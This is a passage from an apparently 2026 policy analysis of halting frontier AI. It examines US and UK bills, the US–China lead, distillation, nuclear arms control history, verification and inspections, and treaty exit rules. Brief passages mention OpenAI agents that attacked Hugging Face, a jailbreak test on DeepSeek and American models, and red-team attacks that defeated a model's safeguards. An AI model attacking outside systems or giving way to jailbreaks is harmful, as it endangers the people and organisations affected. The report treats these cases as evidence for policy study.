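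The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could protect the market leaders if it held smaller companies back too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, has a different complaint. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubts the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption from that law. But wanting both is consistent, since regulation may take years and an exemption could cover the time until then.

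Congress has considered something narrower. In July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, drafted the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which concerns how competition law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill for a while, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). When the customers sued in September, they could still point out that Congress had enacted no exemption. Permission to share information about risks would also fall well short of permission to agree on a limit to the speed of AI development.

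Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Politicians also have an economic reason for caution, because roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

### A ban in one country

A national law would address both problems, since every company would have to slow down and none would need to make a deal. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause on advanced AI would last until the new cabinet-level agency was ready to review models, so its length would depend on how quickly officials set the agency up. A president opposed to AI could prolong the pause by not appointing an agency head, and one who favored AI could shorten it by approving lax rules within weeks. Even without having to set up a new department, American research funders needed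 more than fourteen months to write their latest policy on dangerous pathogens.

Ordinary fines would barely hurt these companies, which makes the threat of dissolution and up to twenty years in prison less extreme than it looks. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, about 0.03% of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Basu says OpenAI was seeking new funds.

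Companies would almost certainly challenge a ban in court. Their best argument might be that the bill is too vague, because the U.S. Constitution requires criminal laws to be clear about what they forbid. As discussed earlier, it is hard to say whether the bill covers models already on sale, though a narrower definition could fix that. Companies might also demand compensation for models the agency destroyed. The government normally has to pay for property it takes, but not always when it destroys something dangerous. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried an apple-tree disease, without paying owners what the cedars were worth. Restrictions on publishing research would raise the free-speech question that the *Progressive* case left unresolved.

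A president might try to act without Congress. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make companies slow down today with little preparation, for instance by making them use all their chips to serve customers for a time, leaving none for training. They don't settle which law would authorise this. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog notes that no existing statute mentions training runs or limits on capability, so a president would have to rely on general powers for emergencies and defence production. The Supreme Court has already ruled that the main emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, doesn't authorise peacetime tariffs. Though a blog comment isn't a legal opinion, this one gives good reason not to assume that an executive order would survive a court challenge.

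British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Sobel's bill would be safer from legal challenge if it passed. Sobel wants "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created", but Stan reports that the government says the bill is not the right approach. A British ban would gain almost no time by itself, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its American parent could move the forbidden work elsewhere. The ban's supporters see it as a beginning, and in their letter they ask the prime minister to build "a coalition of the willing" around it.

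### If the United States stopped and China did not

The United States could gain more time by stopping than a single company could, because the leading companies are American. In November Amodei put their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put it at at least several months and called such estimates "necessarily uncertain". MIRI estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, roughly the time Chinese developers would be expected to need to catch up at their present speed.

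Six months would be enough for about two of the nearly six halvings of danger required in Gan's scenario, where each halving takes 2.9 months of research with all chips assigned to safety. The United States would then have to resume or accept second place, unless it had persuaded China to stop as well.

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total processing power of the chips Huawei makes at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This comparison leaves out the American chips that Chinese developers obtain, which narrow the gap between the countries, and the chips that Google and Amazon make, which widen it. One study estimates that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

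A developer with an eleventh of the compute and the same algorithms would be only about a year behind. The compute used for training has been growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms cut the amount needed about threefold a year, so their combined effect is like having about twelve times as much compute each year. Computing power would help the United States catch up after a pause, but it protects the lead only while companies are using it to train better models.

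Anthropic objects to falling behind partly because of who would lead instead. It fears that the Chinese government would use the best models for repression and war, and it doubts that Chinese developers would be cautious. As of last year, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are good reasons to worry about misuse, but they are weaker evidence that Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of a model, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI.

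Anthropic is also an interested party. It competes with these developers, and it uses the comparison to argue for stricter export controls, which would hurt them. Anthropic thinks that if the United States closed the loopholes and stopped Chinese developers from copying its models, it could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be at least twice the time MIRI expects a pause to gain.

### Slowing those who copy

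The estimate of six months assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace without American progress to follow, which Lifland and colleagues doubt. Chinese companies train some of their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a method called distillation, and they may also steal algorithms or whole models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer advances to copy or steal.

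The size of this effect depends on when copying stops being useful. Let *L* be China's lag in months, and *D* the distance from the best American model to a dangerous one, measured in months of progress at the usual rate. Let *c* be the share of China's speed that comes from following American work. After an American halt, Chinese developers need *L* months to reach the level where the Americans stopped, since they can go on copying what already exists. Beyond that level they have nobody to follow, and the rest takes *D*/(1 − *c*) months. The halt therefore delays the dangerous model by

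delay = L + cD/(1 − c)

Suppose the lag is six months and a dangerous model is twelve months away. If copying contributes nothing to China's speed, the delay is six months, as in MIRI's estimate. If copying accounts for a quarter of that speed, the delay is ten months, and if it accounts for half, eighteen. This calculation leaves out a lot, including chips that China might gain or lose in the meantime, but it shows why people who agree about the lag can still disagree about the value of stopping.

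Anthropic gives the strongest testimony that *c* is large. It says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in export controls and "large-scale distillation attacks". It also argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power, so developers short of chips would struggle to replace American discoveries with their own. If so, they would also struggle to pull ahead during an American pause, which weakens Amodei's argument that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

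On the other side, executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of chips is one of their main constraints, and an American pause would not worsen it. Anthropic itself describes the laboratories' researchers as world-class, and they have made some advances of their own. Distillation also works better for catching up than for overtaking, so an American halt would do little to slow the laboratories for the first six months or so. If American companies kept stronger models unreleased on their servers, a thief could still take them.

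Lifland supports slowing down at home but doesn't expect it to be enough, because the American lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety would take. He still favors the United States pausing first, partly to show China that it is serious about an agreement.

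## How rival states agreed on nuclear limits, and how those agreements ended

In 1963, less than a year after nearly going to war over Cuba, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty devoted to nuclear weapons. Although they distrusted each other and kept building bombs, they agreed to a series of limits over the next half-century, and most other countries promised not to have nuclear weapons. This record is the best evidence that the United States and China could agree to limit AI while remaining rivals, but it includes several failures, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

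### A refused offer and a partial ban

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States, which alone had nuclear weapons, would give them up once the system worked.

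The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all bombs banned and destroyed before any controls began. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their mines and laboratories while the Americans still had about nine bombs, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after giving those up. But the Soviet proposal would have had the Americans disarm on the word of a closed dictatorship. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support it was never carried out. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, which produced a bomb in 1949.

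A halt to AI would raise the same problem of who takes the first risk. China would have to let inspectors into its data centres while American companies kept the better models, and a country that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to accept that. Baruch's plan would probably have failed however it was worded, because the Soviets thought they could soon build their own bomb.

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but they signed no agreement. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb within days. The new series, which included the largest nuclear explosion ever, must have taken months to prepare. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later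 but was not ready to begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962. The informal pause had lasted almost three years, and its end favoured the Soviet Union, which had prepared for it.

Talks on banning all nuclear tests had failed over inspections. Small underground explosions looked like earthquakes on the instruments of the time, so the Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites. The Soviets regarded the visits as spying and offered three at most. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 therefore covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Negotiators finished it in less than two weeks.

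The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both countries moved their testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. A ban on large AI training runs could have the same weakness if developers turned to better algorithms instead.

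### The bargain with everyone else

Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 usually gets much of the credit. The United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted it together because neither wanted more nuclear powers, even among its own allies.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

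Many countries had reasons to accept such an unequal deal. Bombs were expensive, American and Soviet allies already had protection, and a country that gave up the bomb could expect its neighbours to do the same. A halt on AI would also need most of the world to join, though not at first. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. They propose attracting other countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions on those that refuse. Their terms are fairer than the NPT's in one respect, because the leading countries would have to stop too.

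The disarmament half of the NPT bargain has worked badly. Members review the treaty about every five years, and in both 2015 and 2022 they failed to agree on a final document. The next review conference was scheduled for New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, less than three months after the last limits on the American and Russian arsenals expired. The conference can criticise the lapse, but any new limits must come from the countries that own the weapons.

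Frustrated with the nuclear powers, other countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. It came into force in 2021 and bans possession outright. Ninety-five states have signed it, but no state with nuclear weapons has. Its supporters hope it will make having nuclear weapons shameful, as an earlier treaty did for landmines, but no nuclear power has given up a warhead because of it.

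The British lawmakers who want a "coalition of the willing" against superintelligence could end up with a similar treaty, joined by every country except the United States and China, the two most able to build it. They would have more leverage than the countries that oppose nuclear weapons, because makers of advanced AI chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, while the nuclear powers can make bombs without help from the countries that object. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan could put real pressure on the United States and China, if those three members were willing to risk their biggest export industry and, in Taiwan's case, American protection.

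### Counting missiles, 1972 to 2026

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first limits on the American and Soviet arsenals in 1972. An interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Each country counted the other's silos in satellite photographs and promised not to hide its own. But the photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries added thousands by fitting several to each missile.

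The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, limited missile defences. A country with good defences might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through them. Both sides could save money and reduce the danger by staying vulnerable.

A second SALT agreement, signed in 1979, never came into force because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances of approval by the US Senate. Both sides still largely observed it until 1986. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and provided for on-site inspections. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads.

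These agreements came after the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. By then each country could destroy the other even after being hit first, so fifty hidden missiles would hardly have changed the outcome of a war. Each could therefore sign an agreement and accept the risk that the other would cheat slightly.

New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the rules, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China, but China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way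 cuts for that reason. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

China is also behind in AI, so it might refuse limits on the same grounds, depending on how they were designed. If each country had to cut its training compute by half, China would stay behind for good. A single ceiling for all countries, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, would restrict the United States most and let China catch up. China would therefore be more likely to accept a ceiling than a proportional cut, and the United States less likely.

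### How inspections can prevent an agreement

Political scientists have tried to explain why countries so seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arms races are expensive and often leave the rivals where they started. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give the most useful answer for AI in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Their argument has four steps:

1. Two rivals that both arm could keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and share the savings, so a deal ought to exist.
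2. Each would gain by cheating, so each needs to see enough of the other's activities to catch it.
3. What an inspector sees can also help an attacker, by showing where the weapons are or how weak the country is.
4. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of inspection is high enough to catch cheating and low enough to leave both countries safe. Often no such level exists.

A small calculation, much simpler than their own model, shows how the two requirements pull against each other. Let *G* be what a country gains from cheating undetected, *L* what it loses if caught, and *q* the chance of getting caught. Cheating doesn't pay if (1 − *q*)*G* ≤ *qL*, or

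q ≥ G / (G + L)

If the gain from cheating (*G*) equals the loss from being caught (*L*), inspectors need to catch half of all violations. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch 90%. But more thorough inspections also reveal more to a rival, and a country will refuse them if that exposure would hurt it more than the deal would save it. A larger gain from cheating therefore makes agreement harder, even when both sides sincerely want one.

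Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These cases account for nearly 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq is the clearest case. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors although Iraq had few forbidden weapons left, and he had some reason to fear the inspectors. American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed buildings belonging to those services.

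The theory fits SALT well, because satellites had already exposed the silos and counting them revealed no further secrets. It explains 1987 less well, when the Soviet Union accepted the kind of on-site inspections it had refused for decades. It had not become easier to inspect the missiles without revealing secrets, but Mikhail Gorbachev was less afraid of an American attack than earlier Soviet leaders had been, and he needed to save money. How much inspection a country will accept depends on its politics as well as on the weapon, and its politics can change quickly.

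### Technology that civilians also use

AI has thousands of civilian uses, far more than missiles do. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian uses don't rule out an agreement by themselves. In their view, the prospects for one depend on how those uses affect what information inspectors need and what else inspectors learn while collecting it.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. If the two look alike, inspectors have to come closer. *Integration* is how far the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. If it is everywhere, an inspector who comes close will also see trade secrets and military plans that have nothing to do with the agreement. The table shows how the two combine, with examples added for illustration:

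| | Little integration | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Agreement is easiest (missiles in silos) | Inspectors can keep their distance (battleships) |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Inspectors must come close, but see few other secrets (uranium enrichment) | Inspectors must come close and see too much (hacking software) |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" for cooperation. They draw on data covering the whole range of modern weapons technology, not just a few famous treaties. Classifying a technology still takes judgement, and governments can sometimes move one out of the dead zone by choosing more carefully what to forbid.

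AI chips start out in the dead zone. A large data centre is easy to find, but its chips can train a forbidden model, answer a bank's customers or plan an air raid, and the building looks the same from outside in each case. An inspector who goes inside to check might see unreleased model designs, private data and military work. The American companies have more secrets to lose because they are ahead, while China might worry more about revealing how few good chips it has or where it got them.

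A finished AI model is even harder to limit by treaty, because it is easy to hide and nothing about it shows whether its owner will use it for civilian or military purposes.

Scher and colleagues try to escape the dead zone by having inspectors check only whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Inspectors would not need to know what the model was for. Eventually, tamper-resistant devices on the chips would detect this and reveal little else, but until somebody develops them, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access. The superpowers built up trust in the opposite order, starting with satellites and accepting inspectors fifteen years later. An AI agreement would start with its most intrusive inspections, when the parties trusted each other least. A staged version of MIRI's plan would reduce this problem, but only by delaying the strict limits.

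Belief in the danger could help more than any device. A misaligned superintelligence might destroy the country that built it, a risk nobody expected from a hidden bomb. A government that believed this would see a smaller *G* in cheating, possibly a negative one, and would need less proof that its rival was complying. Finke assumes that countries signing an AI agreement would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but governments in 2026 don't act as if they fear it that much.

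In some ways the nuclear comparison holds:

- Rivals can limit a technology without trusting each other, provided that each can check what matters to it.
- Chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of factories, so governments can try to track them from the source.
- Two countries have most of the capability and could set terms for much of the world, as Washington and Moscow did with the NPT.

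In others it breaks down:

- Governments own nuclear weapons and earn nothing from them. Companies own frontier AI, and millions of customers pay to use it.
- SALT could survive some cheating, but a single violation might defeat a ban on superintelligence.
- A thief who copies a model leaves the original where it was, so its owner may never notice. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts.
- Everybody knew what a nuclear bomb did after Hiroshima, while experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would be a catastrophe at all.

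The last difference may matter most for diplomacy, because American and Soviet leaders agreed that a nuclear war would be bad, even as they argued for decades about who should disarm first.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AI came up repeatedly, but they have not agreed to limit its development.

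At the September meeting, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both commitments under its seventh item. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Neither government has made clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

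Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought these steps were useful because working groups can stop disputes from escalating. That seems right given the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI was slow to trace to its own agents. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government, and an early call could prevent retaliation. But the channel only helps once the company responsible has noticed the attack and told its own government.

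Before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described somewhat larger aims, saying the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Comparing tests would help because governments can hardly agree on a dangerous level of ability if they measure it differently. It would also expose relatively little, so Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this kind of cooperation.

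In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed guardrails were good. Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The shared position builds on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

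A promise to keep a human in the decision is nearly impossible to check, because someone who takes two seconds to approve each strike an AI suggests still counts as involved. For the same reason, a state gives up little by making the promise, and it does not restrict the training of new models. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

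The hotline agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union reached in June 1963 is a hopeful precedent for starting small, because they signed the nuclear test ban seven weeks later. But they had been negotiating about tests for five years by then, and each knew what the other would accept. The United States and China have an incident channel and a dialogue, but have not begun to negotiate a limit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thinks both governments may prefer to build trust by starting with something easier than AI and chips, such as farm trade.

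### How countries leave treaties

Supporters of a temporary halt have to say when it ends, and arms control offers surprisingly little guidance. Finke examined the exit terms of nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found none with criteria for deciding that its purpose had been achieved. Some end on a date. Mostly they set out how a single country can leave early:

| Agreement | Duration | Notice required | Who has left |
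|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then made indefinite in 1995 | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Nobody, though Russia suspended participation |
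| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |

(Finke gives six months for the NPT, but Article X of that treaty requires three.)

The nuclear treaties in the table let a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, because President George W. Bush wanted defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia objected but could not stop the withdrawal.

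North Korea shows how a country can abuse the right to leave a treaty. It gave notice that it would leave the NPT in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It kept the reactor it had operated as a member, supposedly for peaceful purposes, along with the fuel. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

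A country could treat an AI agreement the same way. It might accept the infrastructure MIRI proposes offering members, learn from shared safety research, train engineers on permitted models, and then give notice of withdrawal. A treaty could require it to return or shut down the chips before leaving, but a country determined to leave would have little reason to comply, and would keep its trained engineers anyway.

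Leaving out an exit clause would not solve this. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country could then normally leave only if all the other members consented, but it could also cite a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks such a change would probably include a country outside the agreement coming close to having more advanced AI than the members. Governments may also cheat if they feel trapped, or refuse to join at all.

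### Deciding when a halt is over

Finke assumes a limit on training compute that members raise in steps, and compares seven possible rules for raising it. A good rule is *accurate* if it tracks the real risk, even when companies try to game it, and *verifiable* if everybody can see when members have met it. It should also leave countries enough *sovereignty* to want to join, and it helps if there is a successful *precedent*. Finke ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These are qualitative grades from one researcher:

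| Rule for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit stays | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Any member may leave after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
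| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new organisation specifies the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The medium grade for accuracy seems too high for a rule based on incidents. One database lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so members might never see a year with few enough incidents to lift the limit. Anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. A safe record with restricted models is also weak evidence that stronger ones would be safe.

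Progress on safety is what people care about, but nobody has found a reliable way to test for it. A council of experts could vote on whether the danger had passed, though governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the vote. The council could instead publish a list of technical problems to solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A treaty could also require a capable model that withstands attack. Finke describes a system that paid testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its limit too soon.

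Finke recommends setting the limit for five years and deferring the conditions for raising it to a new organisation, which would work them out during that time. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they knew what to restrict, although the AI agreement would begin with restrictions.

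A compute limit fixed for five years would weaken as algorithms improved, before anybody had decided that it was safe to relax it. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, a training run at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve by the end what took 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute at the start, about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under such a limit. The organisation would need the power to lower the limit as well as to propose conditions for raising it.

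Any member could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data centre for them, a member that gave notice that day would be free to train just as the outsider finished building. The notice period is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers analysed. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to build frontier AI joined.

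Four months' notice is riskier for the members that stay. The departing country could use that time to install chips and prepare its code, much as the Soviet Union prepared its tests before September 1961, and start training on the first legal day. Its rivals would begin the same preparations as soon as they received the notice. If either country withdrew from an agreement built around the United States and China, the agreement would in practice end for both.

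MIRI's draft, by contrast, sets no end date for the halt, which its authors expect could last for decades. According to Finke, their proposed conditions for ending it include a scientific consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious global AI project that everybody can monitor. These conditions are more closely tied to the agreement's purpose than a date would be, but they are easy to dispute. A government that wanted to resume could claim that the consensus had been reached, while one that was behind could deny it for as long as delay suited it.

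The two designs also differ in what happens if members cannot agree on whether to continue the halt. Under Finke's, the halt lapses, as New START did, so a single powerful member that wants to build can wait for the deadline. Under MIRI's, the halt continues, so a single powerful member that wants to keep it can block its end. The NPT switched from the first arrangement to the second. Its members had to decide after 25 years how long to extend the treaty, and in 1995 they made it permanent. Countries without nuclear weapons thereby gave up the threat of letting it lapse, which had been their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm.

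## Checking that nobody is cheating

Unlike a country that gives notice before leaving a treaty, one that stays in and cheats gives the other members no warning, so they have to find out for themselves. Inspectors have checked nuclear material for more than fifty years and chemical plants for nearly thirty. The treaty that bans biological weapons has never had inspectors of its own, and the Soviet Union took advantage of that.

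### Counting plutonium

Nuclear inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has its headquarters in Vienna. Much of their work resembles an audit. A plant's operator records all the nuclear material that comes in or goes out, and periodically measures what is actually there. Inspectors check the records and repeat some of the measurements. The gap between the records and the measurements is the "material unaccounted for":

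MUF = (P₁ + X − Y) − P₂

where P₁ is the measured stock at the start, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and P₂ is the measured stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 106 kg, then 4 kg is missing.

A gap in a plant's plutonium records may only be measurement error. Nobody can measure plutonium perfectly when a plant handles it as liquid or powder, and the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at plants that extract it from used fuel. On 800 kg, that is 8 kg, the agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, or roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb. Records alone therefore can't show that a large plant isn't missing a bomb's worth, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits. Solid fuel assemblies are easier to check because inspectors can count them, and the records should match the count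 exactly.

How soon inspectors need to notice a diversion depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into bomb parts. Highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, needs much less work than the uranium in ordinary reactor fuel:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
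| The same, as pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the target is longer than the time a country would need to convert it. But the conversion times assume the country has already built and tested everything else, and they leave out final assembly.

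This system only works for material that a country has declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let inspectors into its main nuclear research centre, but the areas it declared covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA. Iraq did some of its secret weapons work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, according to a Brookhaven National Laboratory history, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010). The inspectors' agreement with Iraq essentially limited them to certain points in declared facilities, and they learned how much they had missed only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

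The IAEA and its members spent the next several years working out a remedy, the Additional Protocol, which they agreed in 1997. A country that accepts it has to describe much more of its nuclear industry. Inspectors can ask whether the description is complete and visit many more places, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*. They can then judge whether the country has undeclared material, as well as whether its declared material is still there. But each country decides whether to accept the protocol.

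The five nuclear powers in the NPT have the most to inspect but have accepted the least inspection. The IAEA's findings for 2024 cover only "selected facilities" in those countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would instead have to examine the United States and China most closely.

### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

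The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons but lets industry keep using the chemicals. Phosgene, for example, was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Members declare the plants that make or use more than small amounts of listed chemicals, and inspectors based in The Hague visit some of them to check the declarations. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, they made about 240 visits a year, choosing from nearly 5,000 sites. Companies can cover up equipment unrelated to the inspection to protect their trade secrets, which would matter to AI companies too.

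Inspectors may interview staff and examine records. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at short notice, which that country has no right to refuse. In principle, this fills the gap that Iraq exploited, but no country has ever used it, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A government that demands a search and finds nothing looks foolish and can expect a demand in return. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Nobody asked for a challenge inspection there, even after investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine.

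The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the convention's official records, and soon after signing, it set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes to develop biological weapons. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

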